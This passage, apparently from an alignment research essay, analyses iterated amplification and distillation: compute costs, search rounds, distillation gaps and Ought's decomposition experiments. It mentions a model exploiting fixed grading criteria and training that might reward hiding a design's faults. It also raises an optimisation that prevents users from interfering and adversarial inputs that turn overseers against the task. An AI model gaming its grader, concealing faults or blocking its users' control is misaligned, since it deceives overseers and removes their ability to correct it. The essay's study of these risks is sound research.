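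### Reinforcement learning also pays for many attempts

The formula compares amplification with training on answers a developer already has. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, now amplification's main competitor, also requires a model to generate a lot of text before it learns anything. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes outputs like the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, none is above average and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

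Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, dealt with this by keeping only tasks on which the model's average score was between 20% and 80%. They still had to spend computation on attempts at the other tasks before discarding them. Guan and colleagues ran 16 searches for most problems in a typical round and kept at most two solutions, so each solution they kept took at least eight searches.

Suppose for simplicity that a call, an attempt and a training step each cost one unit. The cost per problem then depends heavily on how the distilled model learns from the amplified system:

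| Method | Generating answers | Judging them | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning with eight attempts | 8 | Almost nothing | 8 | 16 |
| Imitating one amplified answer, used twice | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Approval, with ten calls to judge each of eight attempts | 8 | 80 | 8 | 96 |
| Approval, with ten calls to write criteria and one to mark each attempt | 8 | 18 | 8 | 34 |

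Imitation could therefore use slightly less computation per problem than reinforcement learning. Approval uses six times as much if the amplified system judges every attempt from scratch. Writing one set of criteria for all eight attempts reduces this to about twice as much, though a model may learn to exploit fixed criteria, as Ye and Benton found.

The computation and time spent on each problem don't show how much the model learns from it. A full answer from an amplified system contains more information than a mark for success or failure, but the model may learn more about its mistakes from its own attempts. Finding out which method needs fewer problems would require a direct comparison on the same tasks.

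Ordinary developers may also start to use amplification without human oversight. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers what would happen if laboratories ran models much more heavily during training. One possible result is a form of recursive self-improvement through iterated distillation and amplification. A laboratory that did this only to make its models more capable would need the same kind of repeated model calls, so what the safe version added to this training would be mostly the overseer's work.

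### Learning a deep search in rounds

Some problems require a search through more possibilities than any system could check one by one. William Saunders, one of the researchers who proposed follow-up projects with Evans, used the example of finding a string of 0s and 1s that passes some test to show how the rounds could make such a search feasible. Each extra digit doubles the number of candidates, so there are about a million strings of 20 digits and about a trillion of 40.

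In the first round, the amplified system searches only short strings, such as those of 20 digits. The distilled model learns to find the solutions faster, for instance by recognising opening digits that never lead to a solution. In the next round, the amplified system uses this knowledge to skip many candidates, so it can search longer strings with less computation than a full search would take. Christiano compared the process to AlphaZero, which searches a small part of the possible moves in a game, trains a network to imitate the result, and uses the network to search more deeply next time.

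Wei Dai objected that the overseer cannot use shortcuts hidden inside the model. In his example, the test also depends on a second string, and the model has learned that the solution's first digit nearly always depends on whether that string contains an odd or even number of 1s. To find a 21-digit solution, the overseer asks one copy to look for a solution that starts with 0 and another to look for one that starts with 1. Each question already fixes the first digit, so the shortcut doesn't help, and each copy still has about a million strings to search.

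Saunders replied that the overseer can ask the model how promising each branch is. Before starting a search, the overseer asks how likely a solution is to start with 0 and how likely one is to start with 1, then tries the better option first. The model learns to answer these questions in the same way as any others. Asking about both options at each of 21 digits takes 42 questions, whereas checking every string takes about 2.1 million checks. If there is one solution and each choice is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the search succeeds on its first attempt 81% of the time. With 90% accuracy, this falls to 11%, and the rest of the time the search has to go back and try other branches. Saunders acknowledged that asking about branches improves the average case but not the worst one.

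Dai then asked about shortcuts that aren't preferences between branches, such as a procedure that turns the second string into a list of good guesses. Saunders answered that the overseer only needs enough usable shortcuts to search a little deeper in each round. He added that a model might apply a procedure learned on short strings directly to longer ones, but admitted that simple deep reinforcement learning was bad at this. He accepted that at some levels of ability an unrestricted system might solve problems that an amplified one could not, and was not sure that his answers entirely fixed the problem.

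Dai's objection is somewhat weaker for current language models, because they can often put into words a method that an overseer can reuse. But a model can pick out the answer that looks right without being able to explain why, and the overseer then has only the model's estimates to work with.

Better evidence supports Saunders's claim that training between searches saves work. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), a model wrote and revised programs to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples. With a 7-billion-parameter model (parameters are the adjustable numbers in its network), search alone stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts. Training the model on the results of its searches led to further gains, and a model of the same size eventually solved 36.25% of the test puzzles. The result doesn't answer Dai's objection,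 because this system could check its programs against the examples and didn't have to pass what it had learned to a separate overseer.

### How many rounds keep helping?

In each round, a developer can devote more resources to producing better answers or to making the distilled model copy them more accurately. One researcher pointed out in an early discussion of the scheme that alternating between the two should be more efficient than relying on either alone. How long this keeps working is an empirical question. The closest recent experiments repeat a cycle of search, self-play or practice followed by training, but none uses a human to split questions.

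Guan and colleagues used a much larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, to produce the solutions for the first round. In later rounds, the small model searched for solutions itself, and the researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original small model on the best ones. They also trained a second model to judge the steps, and it guided the search from the third round onwards. All 747,000 problems came with an answer key, and the researchers trained the small model only on solutions that matched the key, though some of its answers were wrong.

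Kwan and colleagues worked on open-ended tasks such as planning and writing, for which there is no answer key. One copy of a model writes tasks based on a document, and another learns to answer them without being shown the document. A frozen third copy writes marking criteria from the document and grades the answers. The table shows the scores of the models after each round:

| Model | Can a program check the answers in training? | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
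|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Guan and colleagues | Yes | 58.8 | 69.6 | 73.6 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Kwan and colleagues | No | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | |
| Qwen3-8B, Kwan and colleagues | No | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | |
| OLMo-3-7B, Kwan and colleagues | No | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | |

The scores in the first row are for MATH, a set of competition problems, and those in the other rows are averages over eight benchmarks of open-ended work. In three of the four rows, the first round produced more than half of the total improvement. The large teacher may explain this for the mathematics model, but Kwan and colleagues' models had no stronger teacher.

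Other experiments with checkable answers show shrinking gains too. *Search-E1* (2026) alternates outcome-based reinforcement learning with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Its smaller base model answered 41.3% of questions correctly after the first round of reinforcement learning and 43.8% after the third round of self-distillation, improving less in the later cycles. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model learned to rewrite formal proofs so that they were shorter or better organised. The model's results peaked in the second or third round, depending on the measure, then levelled off or declined.

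More rounds can also make a model worse. *Better, Faster* (2026) compares ways of training a small model on its own correct answers to medical questions. Over five rounds, two established methods first improved the model and then made it worse, possibly because it learned too much from easy questions. A new method that collected more hard questions kept improving it, though by less each time. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve a model by repeatedly revising its training data. In 18 of the 23 cases where the agent continued after reaching its best score, its last attempt scored lower. A developer would therefore need to test the model after each round and keep earlier versions.

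These plateaus don't necessarily apply to iterated amplification. Most of the models were small, and some of the experiments may have run out of useful material. Guan and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the search had solved 90% of their problems. They checked 20 of the unsolved problems and found that the answer key was wrong for 19. In Kwan and colleagues' experiments, improvement stopped after the first round unless the copy of the model that wrote the tasks kept learning too. The questions used for amplification would probably also have to become harder as the model improves.

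If iterated amplification did stall after three or four rounds, however, it would stop well short of the large trees that its supporters imagined. With three subquestions per question, a model stands in for only 40 people after four rounds. The overseer could make up for this by asking more subquestions at once:

| Subquestions per question | Rounds | People the final model stands in for | Calls if each round trains on a million questions |
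|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1,093 | 18 million |
| 10 | 4 | 1,111 | 30 million |
| 31 | 3 | 993 | 62 million |

Splitting each question into more subquestions uses more computation but reaches the same size in fewer rounds. It is also harder for the overseer, who has to think of 31 useful subquestions and make sense of 31 replies.

### Delays that more hardware cannot remove

Most of the work within a round can run in parallel, because a million training questions don't depend on one another. Guan and colleagues took about two weeks to produce the first round's solutions on 80 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The next two rounds took three days each on 60 older A100 processors, and the last took a week because they searched much longer for solutions to hard problems. Producing solutions for all four rounds took about 27 days, not counting training. With ten times as many processors, it might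 have taken less than three days. The first round alone used 1,120 processor-days and the other three used 780, so the size of the model that produced the solutions affected total computation more than the number of rounds did.

The rounds have to happen in order because each one needs the model from the round before. The 2018 system ran all its processes at once, but its model still had to learn the easy questions before it could help with harder ones. People who decompose questions also can't respond to a new model's replies until that model exists. And if a developer inspects every new model for signs of deception, as Hubinger proposed, the next round has to wait for the result. Suppose generation, training and inspection take two weeks per round. Four rounds would take eight weeks, which is most of a two-month lead, and ten rounds would take 20 weeks.

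Breaking a question into subquestions also delays each answer. Copies can work on separate subquestions at the same time, but a subquestion that depends on an earlier reply has to wait for it. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, DeepSeek v3.2 found the phrase in 3.6 seconds by itself, 89.3 seconds with one level of recursion, and 344.5 seconds with two. Users would find this very slow, but the delay matters less during training, where many answers can be in progress at once.

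The effect of this delay depends on how often training has to stop for new answers. Reinforcement learning also involves waiting, since it needs fresh attempts after the model changes. If training makes 1,000 updates and has to stop for new answers before each one, an extra 341 seconds per answer adds about four days. The delay would be much longer for long tasks. Suppose one attempt takes an hour and the overseer needs five replies in a row, each taking an hour. Each update then takes four hours longer than in reinforcement learning, and 1,000 updates take five and a half months longer.

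A developer could avoid most of this waiting by collecting answers in a few large batches. With ten rounds and one batch per round, the same four-hour delay adds only 40 hours in total. But the model would then train for longer on answers from an older version of itself, and the amplified system could not use the model's improvements until the next round. Updating the model more often reduces both problems but adds more waiting, and more processors don't remove that tradeoff.

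## Can the fast distilled model match the slow system it imitates?

The distilled model usually loses some of the amplified system's ability. Users notice this loss because they get the distilled model. It also affects training, because the overseer in the next round relies on copies of that model and may build on their mistakes.

### Why a distilled model falls short

The distilled model may be too small to match the amplified system. An overseer with ten copies can give each one a different part of the problem, while the distilled model has to handle the whole problem with the parameters of a single copy. A model that is large enough may still have been trained on too few of the amplified system's answers to learn how to produce them.

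Some work may also be impossible to do in a quick answer. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Suppose the amplified system works through 1,000 calculations, each needing the result of the one before. A network with 100 layers that has to answer immediately can't do 1,000 steps in sequence, however many examples it learns from, unless there is a shortcut. The 2018 permutation puzzle has one, since applying a rule 32 times takes only five doublings. Nobody knows how many of the questions people care about have such shortcuts.

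Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the effects of model size and the amount of data. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and tested how well each predicted ordinary English text. In their formula, the student's prediction error is the teacher's error plus a gap. The gap is the following expression, multiplied by a factor for how strong the teacher is compared with the student:

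(A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ)ᵞ

N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it learns from, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. More data shrinks the second term but not the first, so a small student remains worse than a good teacher however long it trains. The formula describes the general trend, but in some of the experiments the student outperformed its teacher.

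A better teacher also helps only up to a point, beyond which it is so hard to imitate that the student would have learned more from a weaker one. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*, and Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on how well the student can learn, not only on its size. For iterated amplification, this is a reason to improve the model in small steps. Asking 31 subquestions at once reaches a large tree in fewer rounds, but it may put the amplified system too far ahead of the model that has to imitate it.

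Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always caught up with distillation when it had enough data and computation. This matters less for iterated amplification, which is meant for questions where developers don't have a large supply of correct answers.

### How small errors add up

Suppose every answer above depth one requires two correct subanswers, and each distillation adds an independent 1% chance of error. At depth one, where the questions are simplest, the model is right 99% of the time. At depth two, both subanswers must be correct and the new distillation must not add an error, so accuracy is 0.99 × 0.99² = 0.99³. At depth three, it is 0.99 × (0.99³)² = 0.99⁷. In general, accuracy at depth *d* is 0.99 to the power (2ᵈ − 1).

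| Depth | 1% error per distillation | 0.1% error | 0.01% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 53% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

Each extra level roughly doubles the number of places where an error can enter, so the error rate has to halve with each level to keep accuracy the same.

This example is pessimistic because it assumes that one wrong subanswer always ruins the result and that the overseer never notices. Suppose the overseer instead asks each subquestion three times and takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, accuracy levels off at about 98.9% as depth increases, even with a 1% error per distillation. This triples the number of calls, and it only works if the copies make different mistakes. Identical copies given the same question will often make the same mistake. The overseer could phrase the question differently each time,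 or check the replies against facts it can look up.

Distillation can also remove random errors, as the small follow-up to the 2018 experiments suggested. If the amplified system is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are scattered, a distilled model that always gives the most likely answer can be right nearly every time. It loses this advantage if it memorises individual mistakes, or if it samples answers in proportion to their probability and so reproduces the amplified system's error rate.

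Consistent mistakes can instead make the student worse than its teacher. Suppose the amplified system underestimates the cost of tunnels in 60% of the transit plans that include them, always for the same reason. The student learns that the low estimate is the most likely answer and may give it every time. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student inherits its teacher's biases even if the text it trains on is unbiased. In iterated amplification, the next overseer would then use the low estimates to answer larger questions about budgets, and asking three copies would not correct them.

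### Go with and without search

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, gives an early measurement of the gap between a slow system and its fast imitation. Like AlphaZero, it alternated between searching for moves and training a network on the results. It started from completely random play against itself (DeepMind, 2017).

The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network chose moves by itself. Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another, and this 2,130-point gap implies that the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the full program.

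The network was still strong, with a rating close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. Training had therefore transferred a lot of skill from the search to the network, although a large gap remained. The gap didn't stop progress, because each better network also improved the search.

Iterated amplification could progress in the same way, with the distilled model always behind the amplified system but better after each round. The developer would still have a fast model much weaker than the slow one. The result of every Go game also helps correct the network's mistakes, an advantage that amplification lacks.

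### How much language models keep

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested distillation with its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion parameters and learned much of its skill through outcome-based reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used the model to generate 800,000 examples and trained smaller open models to imitate them. These students had no reinforcement learning of their own. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly by reinforcement learning:

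| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

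The first two tests contain competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The largest student in the table scored 87% to 97% as high as its teacher with about a twentieth of the parameters. It also did much better than the model DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. A small model can therefore learn more from a good teacher than from its own trial and error, but someone has to produce the teacher first. DeepSeek expected that surpassing human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

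The students learned from the same 800,000 examples, so the differences between them probably come mostly from capacity. The smallest student's weakest results were on tests other than the easier mathematics one. It scored 33.8 on GPQA Diamond, not far above the average of 25 from guessing among four options.

A more recent small model also has uneven abilities. Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* discusses a model with 3 billion parameters that scores 94.3 on AIME 2026 but 70.2 on GPQA Diamond, where several larger models score above 80. A small network may have room for methods for solving competition problems but not for broad knowledge of science. Self-distillation was only part of this model's training, so the scores don't show how much it contributed.

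DeepSeek's students learned from R1's written reasoning and could reason at length themselves, so their scores don't show that a quick answer can replace a long process. The 2018 design gave the distilled model much less to learn from, because it left out the subquestions. Redwood Research raises a similar concern about future models that reason in a form people can't read. A student trained only on such a model's inputs and outputs has to learn more of the hidden process without examples of it, which could make distillation much less efficient.

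### Cheap copies of expensive abilities

Another weakness of learning from fixed examples is that the student only sees situations its teacher gets into. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has no examples of how to recover, and further mistakes become more likely. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how *on-policy distillation* addresses this problem by having the teacher guide the student on the student's own attempts. In the usual version, the student writes an answer and the teacher rates each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it at that point.

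*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses figures from the Qwen3 developers to compare the computing time needed for on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning. After ordinary distillation, a small model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI processor). On-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Large developers have adopted the technique too. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Nvidia used more than ten specialised teachers to train its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra.

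Redwood Research claimed, without giving a measurement, that copying such abilities takes far less computation than the original reinforcement learning, especially if the student is the base model that the teacher started from. Thinking Machines tested that case by training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then distilling the result back into the original base model. The student reached its teacher's level in fewer than 10 training updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Each of the student's updates also took less computation, so it needed 50 to 100 times less in total.

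Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for strategies that work. The student model only has to learn the final strategy, and it gets feedback on every token instead of a single score for the whole answer. Redwood Research expects distillation to save less computation when it transfers what a model learned in pretraining. Redwood was unsure whether distilling from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, could produce an equally good base model with a fifth of the computation.

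The student in Thinking Machines' test had the same architecture as its teacher, so it was large enough to hold the teacher's ability. An amplified system makes several calls to the model for each answer, so a single copy of the model may not be able to hold the whole system's ability. Distillation that takes little compute also helps ordinary developers, who can train one strong model by reinforcement learning and copy its abilities into smaller ones, whereas a developer using iterated amplification has to distil in every round.

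*On-policy self-distillation* matches iterated amplification more closely. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) explains that the teacher and student in this method are the same model given different information. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues suggested that one more copy of the model could read the subanswers and answer the original question. That copy could act as the teacher, rating each token written by a student that sees only the question.

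On-policy distillation could reduce the number of questions the amplified system has to work on. In another of Thinking Machines' experiments, a student improved from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 after on-policy distillation on about 77,000 questions. The company estimated that the same improvement would have taken about 1.6 million questions if the student had learned from fixed examples. If the subanswers for each question cost 43 cents, as in the earlier example with recursive models, they would cost about $33,000 for on-policy distillation and $690,000 for fixed examples.

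Rating individual tokens doesn't always teach the student how to fix its mistakes. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that led the student astray but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the teacher correct whole steps instead. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, this raised the average success rate by 13.4 points compared with rating tokens. *A Brief Overview* (2026) warns that a student much weaker than its teacher may also be unable to imitate it, which can make training unstable.

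Repeated distillation can also damage a model's existing abilities. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on fixed samples of its own writing, from which it had nothing new to learn, and the model got worse at following instructions. This is possibly because chance differences in each batch push the model slightly away from its starting point, and these changes add up.

On-policy distillation can restore abilities that a model loses in further training. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, and its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original version raised the score to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge. A developer using iterated amplification could do the same, with a model from an earlier round as the teacher.

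### Letting the distilled model reason

A distilled model that can write out its reasoning can work through a long calculation step by step, using earlier results in later steps and going back when something fails. It therefore doesn't have to fit the amplified system's work into an immediate answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* suggests how much accuracy a model can gain from long reasoning and how many more tokens it uses. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that did not reason at length, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Longer reasoning isn't the only possible cause of the gap, since they are different models. But giving GPT-4o more attempts helped little. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 answers raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, probably because separate attempts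 can't build on one another.

Extra attempts are more useful for a model that can already reason. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 with a single answer per problem and 83.3% using its most common answer out of 64. That is slightly above R1's 79.8% with a single answer, but the difference is only about one problem on a 30-problem test. The student closed the gap without further training, but it had to generate 64 answers per problem.

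A developer can therefore choose between spending more on training and spending more to run the model. Suppose generating text costs $10 per million tokens. An answer of 8,793 tokens costs 8.8 cents, while one of 711 tokens costs 0.7 cents. If an extra $49 million of training, a tenth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, made the short answers as good as the long ones, it would pay for itself after about 600 million questions. Busbridge and colleagues note that running a language model typically costs significantly more in total than pretraining it, so a developer with many users has a strong reason to pay for thorough distillation.

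Distillation can also shorten the reasoning. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports an initial experiment in which a version of Qwen3.5 learned from a teacher model to reason more briefly while keeping its performance. But ordinary developers can make the same savings, and their models also reason at length. Iterated amplification is at a disadvantage only to the extent that its models need more computation than rival models to produce equally good answers.

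The developer also has to decide how the distilled model learns to reason. It could imitate the overseer's subquestions and replies, which people can inspect, but it would inherit any inefficiency in how the overseer split the problem. The developer could instead let it reason freely and reward it for reaching the amplified system's answer. The model might then need fewer steps, but nobody would have approved them.

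The distilled model has to compress the tree's work if the scheme is to compete, because a model that reproduced every step of a large tree would need nearly as much computation as the tree. Hubinger wrote that "significant compression" is necessary for training competitiveness, and that a model that achieved it could become stronger than the systems it learned to imitate. Compression also weakens the inspections in his version of the scheme, where the human and the earlier model inspect the new one. Together, these inspectors are at least as strong as any system the new model learned to imitate, but the new model may become stronger than the inspectors if it compresses those systems' work well enough.

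## Can decomposed human reasoning reach what outcome rewards reach?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning can strengthen a method that leads to good results even if nobody understands it, whereas iterated amplification can only teach a model what an overseer knew to ask for and could assess. If people can't explain the best methods for a task, a model trained by amplification may never learn them.

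In 2018 Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or reject it because they don't understand it. Rejecting it is safer, but a developer who always rejects such designs gives up many things the AI could do.

Amplification is supposed to let the overseer ask one copy of the model why the magnets are arranged as they are, ask another to check a calculation, and keep dividing the problem until each piece is simple enough to judge. This works if the design rests on an argument. But a model that has tried millions of layouts in a simulator may have learned only which ones tend to work, without any argument that the overseer could break into pieces.

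### Knowledge that people can't put into words

People have skills like this too. One is translation, which Dai gives as an example of work that is hard to split. Christiano explains in *Universality and security amplification* that someone who learned to translate from many pairs of sentences may be able to use that skill only by translating, so they cannot divide it into steps.

An overseer could avoid the problem by reading whole sentences. Christiano wanted to split them anyway because some inputs, which he called attacks, might turn a cooperative person against the task. For example, a clever argument for sabotaging the work would persuade ten copies of the same person, not just one. He hoped attacks have to be fairly complex, so that people who see only simple questions never encounter one. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million randomly chosen questions contain no attack, but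 quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

Christiano defined a question's complexity by imagining a person who picks questions at random, half the time by taking a subquestion of another random question. If μ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, its complexity is −log μ(Q), so the more common a question is, the simpler it is. "When did this happen?" can come up while someone works out whether an event caused the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu. So many questions can lead to it that it is more common than any one of them. With 16 subquestions per question, a subquestion is simpler than the question it came from (its parent) if someone who saw the subquestion would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition and expected a better one to replace it.

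This kind of splitting removes information that a translator needs. For example, the French word *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and someone who sees only that word can't tell which the author meant.

Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to keep splitting tasks even if the system ends up knowing no French and has to consult a dictionary. He called the result an impoverished overseer, which can answer only the billion most common questions. He thought the important question was whether this overseer is still *universal*, meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily capable, apart from any facts they lack. If it is, the system could relearn French from books and speakers.

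Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that the loss would go well beyond translation, because working out what a request means, or what a user would object to, also depends on knowledge that people can't reach by introspection. Language is often ambiguous in ways that a person with a shallow grasp of it doesn't notice, so the impoverished overseer would take requests too literally. Dai also asked what amplification would add if the system had to learn these things from outside sources, since a developer could apply ordinary machine learning to the same sources.

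Learning an ability through decomposed reasoning may also require another ability that is harder to learn. To rebuild translation from explicit rules, a model has to be good at applying linguistics, and at the time models could be trained to translate but not to apply linguistics well. Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on amplification.

Pretraining has since made the problem less severe. A current language model has already learned translation from an enormous amount of text, so an overseer can use that skill by giving a copy of the model the whole sentence. This gives up some of the protection, because the copy now reads everything an attacker might have put in the sentence. A developer who cares mainly about keeping pace would surely accept that, and would probably lose little by not splitting the task. A prompt that led models through translation step by step had achieved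 the best results on a standard test, but *Please Translate Again*, by Wu, Aycock and Monz, found no clear evidence that the steps were responsible.

### Insight and search

Dai made a similar argument about creative insight. Someone thinks about a problem for hours or years, and then a solution comes as if from nowhere. Dai suspected that the brain builds and tests ways of looking at the problem and uses them to guide a search. People can't inspect the rules behind that search, so they can't pass them on to an amplified system. A reinforcement learning agent trained in increasingly difficult virtual environments could develop such rules itself.

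Christiano replied that if a reinforcement learner can become creative, amplification can too, because the amplified system can run the same search for solutions and the rounds of training can make that search practical. He said this was "pretty clear if you don't care about alignment", but conceded that the difficult part is searching without introducing harmful optimisation.

A search finds whatever proposal the overseer rates highest, even if it is harmful. Suppose one proposal in a million is harmful but looks better to the overseer than any good one. A search through 1,000 proposals has a 0.1% chance of including one, but a search through ten million will almost certainly include several, and the overseer will choose one of them. William Saunders pointed out that human creativity mostly avoids this problem, because people search a small space and their habits keep them in familiar parts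 of it. He suggested that the amplified system could use whatever search rules people can state and keep its search short, though its solutions would be worse. Dai thought such a system would lose to one without these limits.

Harmful optimisation can also start with a question that seems innocent. In one of Christiano's examples, an overseer should ask for a way to make the user some toast, with its advantages and drawbacks worked out at the same time as the method, rather than for the fastest way. In a more serious case, the overseer asks what the user wants and then which behaviour would be best by those values, and the second answer might include preventing the user from interfering. Christiano thought that avoiding such questions would probably require a larger tree for the same performance, though he hoped that the distilled model would need little extra computation.

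As Hubinger argued, training on approval instead of imitation could find ideas that imitation would miss, but it may also reward ideas that only sound convincing. If a model proposed accelerator layouts for the amplified system to score, training could reward it for hiding their faults. The human could instead score each answer by how closely it matches what they would have said before seeing it. Hubinger notes that the limit of this training might again be HCH, which would remove much of the danger but also the unfamiliar ideas that made approval attractive.

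### Ought's experiments

Ought, a research organisation that works on automating open-ended reasoning, tested how well people can reason when the work is divided among them. In some early experiments, each person worked on a programming problem for about ten minutes and then left notes for the next. One participant made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step. For example, a problem about prime numbers needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Other problems came with ten pages of failed attempts, which could take the whole turn to read.

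Other experiments, described in Ought (2018), used trees of questions and limited how long each person could work and how many characters could pass in and out of their workspace. People without these limits, called oracles, answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works, and the other participants answered the rest.

In 2019, Ought switched from having participants split up tasks to having them split up the evaluation of experts' work (*What we do and why*, 2019). More than 60 people took part, for over 150 hours a week in total.

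The main result comes from an experiment with Roger Ebert's film reviews (Ought, 2020). An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they could call true or false with at least 90% confidence. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, from subclaims and short quotations. A different expert added quotations that counted against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

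| Form of the argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

With subclaims, 10 of the 11 claims that the method accepted were true. But it rejected more than half of the true claims, and rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. The researchers also chose the cut-off for each row after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping over 80% of the accepted claims true. With two other cut-offs, the accuracy in the bottom row was 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed a lot about the same step, and Ought said that the results don't show whether subclaims made a significant difference.

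In one case, judges accepted the false claim that a film is about high-school activists. The quotations in its favour called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Other remarks in the review made this clear, such as one that a character had finished college, but no short quotation did. Judges also failed to notice when an argument lacked necessary evidence, which contributed to the mistakes on eight of the nine false claims that Ought examined. Half of the true claims that the method rejected had only indirect support. For example, a paragraph can show that a critic likes a film even if no single sentence does. As in Dai's translation example, the meaning in these cases depends on the whole text and is lost when the text is split into pieces.

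The experiment also took a lot of work. Judges gave 1,552 estimates on the 49 arguments with subclaims, about 32 for each, to learn what one person could have found out by reading one page. That much work would make sense only for material that nobody can read in full.

This is weak evidence about large trees, because the arguments averaged about four steps and the judges had no AI to help them. Ought expected better results from larger trees and from rebuttals that could contain explanations as well as quotations, but it ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters. In an online discussion, one researcher pointed out that amplification could work even if people never achieve anything impressive in such experiments, because trained models could stand in for trees far larger than any group of participants could produce. That is a fair defence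 of the scheme, but it also means that experiments of this size can't provide much support for it.

### What outcome rewards have added

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental model from early 2025, shows what a model can learn by trial and error. DeepSeek trained a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct final answers and a required format, without showing it worked solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. It began to write much longer answers, check its own work and try other approaches when one failed. It also mixed languages, which made its reasoning hard to read.

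The model may have discovered how to think this way during training, or training may only have made it use habits it already had, since pretraining text contains many examples of people checking their work. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct, a measure called pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* in one attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

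The number of attempts can reverse a comparison. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt on 90 out of 100 problems and no chance on the rest. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30:

| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 63% |
| 16 | 50% | 70% |
| 32 | 73% | 70% |
| 256 | 90% | 70% |

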